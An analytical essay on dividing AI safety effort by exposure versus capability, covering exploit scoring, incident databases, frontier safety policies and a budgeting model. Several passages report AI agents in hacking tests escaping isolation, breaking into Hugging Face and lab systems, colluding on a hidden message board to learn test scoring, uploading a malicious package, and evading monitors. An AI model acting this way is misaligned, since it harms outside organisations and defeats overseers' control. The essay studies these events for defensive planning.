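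*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the history of cyberattacks is a biased guide to disasters because of attackers' incentives, not because it contains too few cases. Most attackers want money, and robbing targets at the edge of the financial system is usually profitable, so the history consists mostly of their attacks. Someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible would attack the infrastructure that everyone relies on. A longer record would help only if it covered attackers of this second kind.

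If 1 percent of losses come from attackers who want to cause harm, and each of these losses is bigger than any that a profit-seeker causes, then these attackers cause all of the worst 1 percent of losses, and the profit-seekers' behaviour doesn't affect the average size of those losses. This theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so it isn't evidence that such attackers are common. But it explains why we would learn very little from years of data on stolen model access about a person who wanted to use a model to start an epidemic.

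### What happened with software flaws

For years, security teams have had to choose whether to prioritize software flaws by severity or by likelihood of attack. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a US government white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), cites figures showing that companies fix about 16 percent of their flaws a month. Attackers have been seen using only about 5 percent of all published flaws. The monthly fixes would be enough if they always included the flaws attackers will use, but nobody knows in advance which ones those will be.

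The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the closest equivalent to capability-weighted allocation, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using properties such as how much control it would give an attacker. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) resembles exposure-weighted allocation. It uses machine learning to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, based on information such as the flaw's age and whether attack code is public. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. EPSS also learns from the sensors of a small number of monitoring companies, so gaps in their data affect its estimates.

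The third tool is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, maintains it. The catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). CISA includes only flaws that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure and that have a fix or workaround.

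Private lists of exploited flaws are much longer than CISA's official list. For the first half of 2026, CISA's list has 82 flaws, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239, and VulnCheck counted 495, a number equal to 1.4 percent of the flaws published in that period. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on them. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list, so a flaw's absence from that list is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

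An "exploited" flaw can also have anywhere from one victim to thousands. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws never turn up in more than one in 5,000 organizations.

### Does prediction beat severity?

The makers of EPSS report a large saving. A company that fixed every flaw with a severity of 7 or higher would have to deal with 50.7 percent of all flaws, and would cover 74.6 percent of those that attackers used in the next 30 days. With EPSS it could cover about as many by fixing only 6 percent, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. (This treats every flaw as equal work, though some take minutes to fix and others take weeks.)

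Both methods did less well in an outside test. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores each new flaw had 30 days after it was published. They used each method to select 5 percent of the flaws, then checked which ones CISA added to its list over the next 180 days.

| | March 17 to December 31, 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws considered | 38,368 | 15,141 |
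| Flaws each method could pick | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to CISA's list | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, picked by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Picked by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Picked by neither | 21 | 6 |

Picking at random would have found about two of the 40 in 2025. EPSS found eight times as many, and CVSS found two and a half times as many. The early 2026 numbers are too small to show which method is better.

CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. In 2025, 1,678 of its 1,919 places went to flaws tied at 9.8, which the researchers had to choose by order of publication. Even with the luckiest choice among the tied flaws, CVSS would have included nine of the 40, still far fewer than EPSS. An AI developer that rated most of its deployments "high risk" would have the same trouble deciding where to start.

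EPSS found 40 percent of the exploited flaws in this test, compared with about 75 percent in its makers' test. The makers included old flaws that attackers use month after month, whereas Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only new flaws that weren't yet on CISA's list. Predicting that a familiar attack will continue is probably easier than predicting a new one. (A version released in June 2026 is more accurate by its makers' measure, but neither test covers it.)

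The US government now uses both kinds of information. In June 2026, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to prioritize patches by whether the affected system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much technical damage it would cause. Deadlines range from three to 60 days, and agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*).

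Low counts are also easy to misread. Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with Claude, but only 126 had been published and attackers had used one. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far doesn't justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery.

That conclusion seems premature. Garrity's method can't detect attacks on the thousands of unpublished findings, and owners may have fixed some flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the programme. The median exploited flaw also reaches VulnCheck's list 80 days after publication. The data stop in June, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency has reported since September.

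### Where the parallel fails

The lessons from software apply well to the ordinary software in AI products. VulnCheck's 495 flaws include 28 in products such as gateways, agents and tools for building models, and a company can look up EPSS scores for these flaws as it would for any others.

Figures for the share of known software flaws that attackers exploit carry over badly to attacks on the model itself. A software flaw has a catalogue number, a list of affected versions and, usually, a fix. Attackers can reword a jailbreak indefinitely, so blocking one wording may not stop the next, and nobody can list all the jailbreaks that might work on a model and calculate what share attackers use.

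Prediction also needs a long record of attacks. EPSS had evidence of attackers using about 12,000 flaws every month. No such record exists for biological attacks planned with a language model, so a system trained on past attacks would have no examples from which to estimate their probability. A network of sensors could not collect these examples either, because normally only the developer or operator can see a user's conversation with a chatbot, and nobody but the user can see it if the user runs an open-weight model at home.

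The consequences of a miss also differ. EPSS missed 24 of the 40 flaws that CISA listed after the 2025 test, but it is still useful because most companies can install a fix once they hear that attackers have hit someone else. That works only when everyone else can tolerate the first victim's loss.

### AI incident databases

The two best-known public databases of AI incidents are much smaller than the lists of software flaws. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have become incidents. Both databases cover accidents as well as attacks and depend mainly on news stories.

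Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident has to pass before it appears in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge that it meets their rules for inclusion. Differences at each stage compound. If one kind of incident has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, 53 percent will reach the database. If another kind has a 50 percent chance at each stage, fewer than 2 percent will.

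A shocking chatbot reply in English is easily noticed, reported and added to an incident database. If a hijacked assistant stole a company's emails, the company might not notice, and if it did, it would have little reason to tell a journalist. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also notes that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

A few people or a change in procedure can affect the totals. The AI Incident Database received 84 percent of its submissions from 123 named contributors. The OECD's monitor automatically groups news articles within a four-day window, so it may count a follow-up story a week later as a second incident.

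Mengesha and colleagues argue that a rising total combines more reporting, more use of AI, and more harm per use. They tried to separate these for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The number of matching entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose at least five-thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated conversations probably comes from three entries about general patterns, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

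### Breach surveys

Surveys can reach victims who never talk to the press. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20 percent of organizations reported a breach of AI models or applications, up from 13 percent in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

All 602 organizations in the 2026 survey had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of all organizations had an AI breach. The increase is also ambiguous. If twice as many of these organizations were using AI in 2026, the risk for each one that used it could have fallen. The "one in four" in the title refers to something else, namely attackers who used AI, mostly for impersonation and malware. (IBM sells security products.)

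The survey is more informative about causes. Compromised connections, applications or plug-ins were the most common cause, at 27 percent, tied with badly configured cloud systems. That fits the evidence from gateways and stolen tokens, where attackers mostly got in through the software around the model.

IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, while the median in the British survey is £0. Both can be right because IBM averaged the losses of organizations that had suffered a data breach, while the British survey reported the median for a sample in which about half the affected businesses had seen nothing worse than phishing emails. The expected-loss formula requires the average loss over all successful attacks on a given kind of deployment, which neither survey provides.

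### What data sharing would fix

The figures missing from public databases often exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and the businesses that use their models can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, while those databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered.

New laws will make little of this information public. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union requires reports of serious incidents for some systems, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires public disclosure. A business whose chatbot gave away refunds would not have to report it under either one.

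The most useful addition to attack counts would be the total number of conversations. If operators published it with the number of attempts and their definition of an attempt, as the GOV.UK team partly did, others could compare attack rates. Sharing lists of attacking addresses would also reduce double counting. For example, Pillar Security and GreyNoise both recorded what was probably the same reselling business.

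*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording near misses, which are failures caught before they take effect. Aviation already has a mature system for reporting these in confidence. For an AI agent, a near miss might be a payment that the model requested because of a planted instruction, but that a spending limit blocked. Nobody lost money, so it wouldn't appear in an incident database, but the operator could learn from it how much depends on the spending limit. Recording near misses is one of the few ways to measure risk that good defences keep out of incident counts.

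Sharing data can narrow the range of possible rates for disasters that haven't happened yet. An operator that has run one deployment for ten years without a disaster can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly chance of one is below 26 percent. If 100 such operators pooled their records, that limit would fall to 0.3 percent. For a disaster costing £1 billion, this still allows an expected loss of £3 million a year for each deployment. Applying these limits to next year assumes that its models and attackers will be like those of the past ten years.

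## Safeguards set by capability, and harm without an outside attacker

The companies that build the most capable models decide how much protection a model needs by testing it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than waiting for a record of attacks. If the model passes a threshold, they add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that these companies' policies share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready and to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities.

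### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

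GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had them, partly because the model had found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a complete attack. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later.

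"Critical" therefore means that a model needs strong safeguards, and OpenAI decided that Astra's were strong enough. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's own refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and bans accounts.)

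Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has *critical capability levels*, which mark the abilities that call for the strictest precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some precautions before a model reaches these levels, and ends its risk assessments with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some fields.

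Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. Its first policy, in 2023, required a set of safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the next set in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect in February. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and moves the old safety levels to an appendix. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, which is a much weaker commitment than its 2023 promise to pause.

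The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. These reports could reflect expected loss better than a threshold does, because they can account for how many people use a model and what those people can do with it. Version 3.3, from May 2026, kept capability thresholds and revised the one for chemical and biological weapons.

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to judge whether a model has crossed it, and those tests are getting harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

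### Who gets access

These policies are the clearest examples of allocating safety effort by capability, but they also consider the deployment context. OpenAI considers how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. It first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk.

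Anthropic published a similar plan in 2024. The safeguards would depend partly on "the deployment context and group of expected users", and a partner who needed looser safeguards would first go through extra vetting. The later split between the public Fable and the restricted Mythos follows the same idea.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to fix their own security flaws. A restriction that delays a hospital's security team for a month could do more harm than good if attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. If they can't, the restriction gives everyone more time to fix their systems. The right amount of restriction therefore depends partly on what other developers have released, which no one can learn by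 testing a single model.

### What the law covers

According to GovAI, lawmakers used the companies' policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Unlike California's law, the EU law regulates particular uses as well as powerful models.

| | EU AI Act, powerful models | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Usually more than 10²⁵ calculations in training | A listed use, such as screening job applicants, grading exams or assessing credit | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, with most duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
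| Main duties | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, protect against tampering | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |

Under the EU's list, a small model that ranks job applicants faces stricter rules than a stronger one that recommends shoes. This makes sense given the evidence from hiring, where applicants hide text in their résumés without knowing which model will read it. But the list is based on how much a decision affects people's lives and rights, not on where attackers are active. Customer service isn't on it, so the assistant that let strangers take over Instagram accounts doesn't obviously fall into any of its categories.

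SB 53 has no list of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published in May, explains how the company's practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Both laws use training compute as a rough proxy for capability. Compute is easy to measure, but a developer who distils a stronger model can get some of its abilities with far less compute.

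California's law is more explicit than the EU's Act about models that a company uses only internally. It requires the largest developers to give the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The EU's Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although its code of practice asks developers to assess severe risks throughout a model's life. The difference matters because some of the most serious incidents in 2026 happened during testing.

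### Why act before attacks appear

Waiting for attacks before building safeguards is risky because the first successful attack could cause an irreversible disaster, such as an epidemic, and because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its protections with each release after that, but it still had to delay parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that began building such a system after the first serious attack would have to withdraw its model or leave it poorly protected in the meantime,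 and it couldn't withdraw a model whose parameters it had already released.

Past attacks are also a poor guide to what a new model can do. The best recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for testing how well models can hack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency.

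The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

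The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, these advantages can't explain why it always failed and its successor always succeeded. The successor's twelve successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent.

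The speed of this change caught the institute off guard, according to an AFP story in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by saying organizations must reassess their resilience now.

Any count of attacks from before September 2026 covers a period when the public had no access to GPT-6 Astra. This includes Anthropic's nine months of cases, which contain almost no misuse of its most capable models. Using those counts to forecast attacks in 2027 means assuming that the new abilities make little difference.

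For the expected-loss formula, the range result is mainly evidence that a successful jailbreak of Astra could now cause far greater losses than one of GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't supply the missing forecast of how many people will try to use Astra for hacking, or how many of them will get past its safeguards.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so the test would show their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

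In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

The isolation failed, and OpenAI had no monitoring on the model as a backup. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the models its employees were using and on the main training runs, because it considered these the riskiest.

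So OpenAI was already trying to allocate safety effort by danger, and it still missed this case. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol never solved Zero Energy. If the research model was no better at hacking than Sol, a test of a single agent could easily have made it look safe, because hundreds of agents working together may do what one can't.

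OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that later tests suggest the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the break-in. The model that broke out had reduced safeguards because it was part of a test.

In response to the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28 and announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

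### Anthropic's four cases

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have lost control of hacking tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions that their models had also reached real organizations during tests.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. It analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where other people could have downloaded it.

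People caused part of the problem by giving the models false information about where they were. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

The incidents at the two companies expose a weakness in how capability thresholds work in practice. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers reduce its safeguards and ask it to hack something difficult. If the test environment's isolation fails, they have created the situation that the threshold was meant to prevent. Skipping the tests would be worse, since the company would release a model without knowing what it could do. But the tests need protection in proportion to the abilities they might reveal, including ones nobody expects.

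### What a count of attacks would miss

No outside attacker was involved in any of these incidents. A team that allocated its effort strictly by exposure would have counted no attacks on its internal tests and left them unprotected when the break-in happened.

The expected-loss formula can still cover such cases if "attack attempts" becomes the number of tasks in which a model could do harm on its own. To use invented figures, suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month with access to tools, and in one task in 200,000 an agent breaks into a system. That would be five break-ins a month with no outside attacker. A developer can count its own agents' tasks far more easily than it can count potential attackers.

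Developers can also estimate the second number before a disaster happens. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If employees gave Astra more than twice as much work, the total number of such cases could still rise.

### Is safety a property of the model?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call a model dangerous. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), arguing that whether an output is harmful usually depends on who asked for it and what they do with it, which a model often can't know. A phishing email, for example, may look just like a legitimate marketing email. A model that writes ordinary emails will help some criminals, but refusing to write anything a criminal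 could use would make it useless to honest customers. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For phishing, these include email filters and browsers that block malicious sites.

Much of the evidence on attacks supports them. The British shop's chatbot did little damage because the checkout rejected its discount code, and a login requirement protects a model server whichever model it runs. The break-ins during tests partly support them too. If Anthropic's test environment had been properly disconnected from the internet, the same models could have behaved just as recklessly without harming anyone outside it.

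Defenders of capability thresholds reply, among other things, that some harms have no good defence once a model has helped someone attempt them. Email filters can catch many phishing messages, but nothing comparable would protect people from a dangerous virus if someone had instructions for making it. Laboratories and suppliers can make the virus harder to produce, but the model's developer may have the best chance to intervene.

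Another reply is that a capable agent can change its own context. An assessment that a model is safe because it has no internet access holds only as long as the model can't get that access. A weak model can't change the restrictions on its deployment, but the agents in OpenAI's July test treated theirs as obstacles to get past. Capability and context are therefore not entirely separate, because a developer has to know what a model can do before deciding which restrictions will contain it.

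Direct evidence also shows that models behave differently in the same context. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with decoys, in which models were given extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried in the same environment, so the difference must have come from the models.

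That result calls for some caution, because a model that recognized the decoys would also leave them alone. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. Testers may therefore have more trouble telling whether a model is well behaved or has noticed the test. Still, the fall from 56 percent to zero is large, and training probably accounts for at least some of it.

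The comparison also shows why capability alone is a poor measure of danger: a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to misuse its abilities without being asked. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol but was less likely to attack the wrong target in this test. However, Astra would be more useful than Sol to a malicious user who got past the safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about people misusing models, and their argument is strongest there, particularly for everyday crimes such as phishing. It is weaker for rare catastrophes and for agents that act in ways nobody asked for, but even then it is a good reason to doubt any claim that a model is safe in every deployment.

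### Different protections at different stages

OpenAI's newer plans combine the two views. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The company relies on different protections in each, as 日本時事新聞 summarizes:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
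| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, with access to company systems | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organizations | The model's own good behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse |

A model in the research stage hasn't finished its safety training, so OpenAI doesn't yet trust its behaviour to prevent harm. The company now keeps the training of its most advanced models off the internet and monitors all their activity. It also has a central control that can stop research models within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any such advanced training run.

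On September 20, an agent in a training exercise got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

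## How to divide a safety budget across deployments

Isolation, monitoring, filters and vetting all take money, staff time or computing power, and a team that uses these on one deployment can't use them on another. To divide them well, the team needs to estimate how much they would reduce the expected loss from each deployment, as well as how large that loss is. A large loss may be very hard to reduce, while an afternoon's work might remove most of a smaller one.

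A better rule is to put each additional dollar where it reduces expected loss the most. Suppose the last dollar spent on a chatbot prevents $3 of losses, and one more dollar spent on an email assistant would prevent $5. Moving a dollar from the chatbot to the assistant lowers the total loss by $2. The team can keep moving money until the last dollar prevents the same loss in every funded deployment, and no unfunded deployment offers a better return. If the team can also choose the size of its budget, it should stop adding money when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses.

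This procedure works when protection has diminishing returns. Some defences, like a wall, do nothing until they are complete. For these, the team has to compare whole projects instead of individual dollars.

Exposure and capability both affect how to divide the budget, because both affect the expected loss. But the team also needs to know how much a given defence would reduce that loss, which neither attack logs nor capability tests measure.

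### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known mathematical version of this rule comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a firm wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The model uses three numbers:

- **t**, the probability that someone attacks
- **v**, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security
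- **λ**, the loss from a successful attack

Gordon and Loeb combine the first and last into L = tλ, so the expected loss without further spending is vL. If the firm spends an amount z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). The net benefit is the loss prevented minus the money spent:

**net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

The firm should increase z until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

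Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar helps, but less than the one before. Enough spending can bring the probability of a successful attack close to zero, but never to zero. They also assume that spending has no effect on t, so attackers don't give up when the defences improve.

For two families of functions S, they proved that the best investment is less than vL/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. One family is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. Suppose L is $400,000 and half of attacks succeed, so that the expected loss is $200,000. With α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the best investment is about $41,400, or 21 percent of the expected loss, and it lowers that loss to about $141,400. Beyond that point, each extra dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses.

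The 37 percent ceiling doesn't hold for every kind of defence. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justifies spending nearly 50 percent of the expected loss. The figure can approach 100 percent if one technical condition is relaxed. This happens when each dollar helps almost as much as the one before until the risk is gone. If a $90,000 repair removes a $100,000 expected loss in this way, the firm should pay for the whole repair.

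The model is more useful as a warning against giving the most money to the biggest risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, uses the example of an invented manufacturer with many databases. Two of them would each cost the company $100 million if breached. One has an 80 percent chance of a breach and the other a 20 percent chance, so the expected losses are $80 million and $20 million. Under the guide's assumptions about how well spending prevents breaches, the manufacturer should spend $3 million on the riskier database and $4 million on the safer one. The first $3 million lowers the riskier database's expected loss to about $1.3 million, so a fourth million would save only about $600,000. Spending reduces the expected loss more slowly for the safer database, so the fourth million still just pays for itself there.

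Gordon and Loeb say that their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. In the model, a certain loss of $10 million is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, but many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. The 37 percent figure is therefore no reason to limit safety spending on a language model that could help someone start an epidemic.

### Three deployments and one budget

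Consider a company with three deployments. All the figures are invented.

| Deployment | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support bot | 100,000 | 1% | $50 | $50,000 |
| Agent that makes payments | 1,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Restricted frontier model | 10 | 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

If the company has $100,000 to spend on safety, it could divide the money in proportion to attempts, to the loss from one success, or to expected loss:

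| Deployment | By attempts | By worst case | By expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support bot | $99,000 | Less than a cent | $478 |
| Agent that makes payments | $990 | $2 | $3,828 |
| Restricted frontier model | $10 | $99,998 | $95,694 |

The agent gets almost nothing under any of these rules. But suppose that $50,000 would halve the expected loss from either the support bot or the agent, and would cut the frontier model's by only 1 percent. This could happen if the agent had no spending limit yet, while the frontier model already had vetting and filters. The $50,000 would save $25,000 if spent on the bot, $200,000 if spent on the agent, and $100,000 if spent on the frontier model. The agent should come first, and the bot shouldn't be funded because the spending would exceed the savings.

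Priorities change as the budget grows. Halving the agent's loss a second time would save $100,000, the same as the first payment for the frontier model, and a third halving would save only $50,000. If each further $50,000 kept cutting the frontier model's remaining loss by 1 percent, each payment would save nearly $100,000 at first. The company could then make about 69 payments, or almost $3.5 million in total, before the next one would save less than it cost. A team with $50,000 should therefore spend it on the agent, while a team with $3 million should spend nearly all of it on the frontier model.

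The order also depends on the 1 percent figure. If $50,000 cut the frontier model's loss by 3 percent, it would save $300,000, and the frontier model would come first. It would be hard to predict whether a new safeguard would reduce such a rare loss by 1 percent or 3 percent.

Now suppose that only 0.001 percent of attacks on the frontier model succeed, instead of 0.1 percent. The model's expected loss falls to $100,000, a quarter of the agent's. Cutting that loss by 1 percent would save $1,000, so on these figures the company shouldn't spend another $50,000 on the model.

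The company can't tell from its own logs which rate is right. With ten attempts a year, it would wait about a century on average for the first success, even at the higher rate. Testers can make more attempts, but they would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, and about 300,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.001 percent. They would also have to be as skilled as the real attackers.

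If the company thinks the two rates are equally likely, it should plan for the average of the two expected losses, $5.05 million, rather than choose the rate it prefers. A 1 percent cut would then save $50,500, which barely covers its cost. (Capability thresholds avoid this calculation, since they require safeguards whatever the estimated attack rate.)

### Attackers who change targets

In these examples the number of attempts stays the same whatever the company does. Real attackers can respond, as Zhipu's researchers did when they gave up on Fable.

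Suppose a company runs two payment agents, A and B, and attackers divide 1,000 attempts a year equally between them. Each attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding and each success costs $20,000, so the company loses $200,000 a year through each agent. The company halves the attackers' success rate at A. If the attackers stay where they are, this saves $100,000 a year. If half of A's attackers move to B, it saves $50,000, and if they all move, it saves nothing.

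The company could even end up worse off. If each success at B costs $50,000, the company loses $700,000 across the two agents before the change and $1 million once all the attackers move to B.

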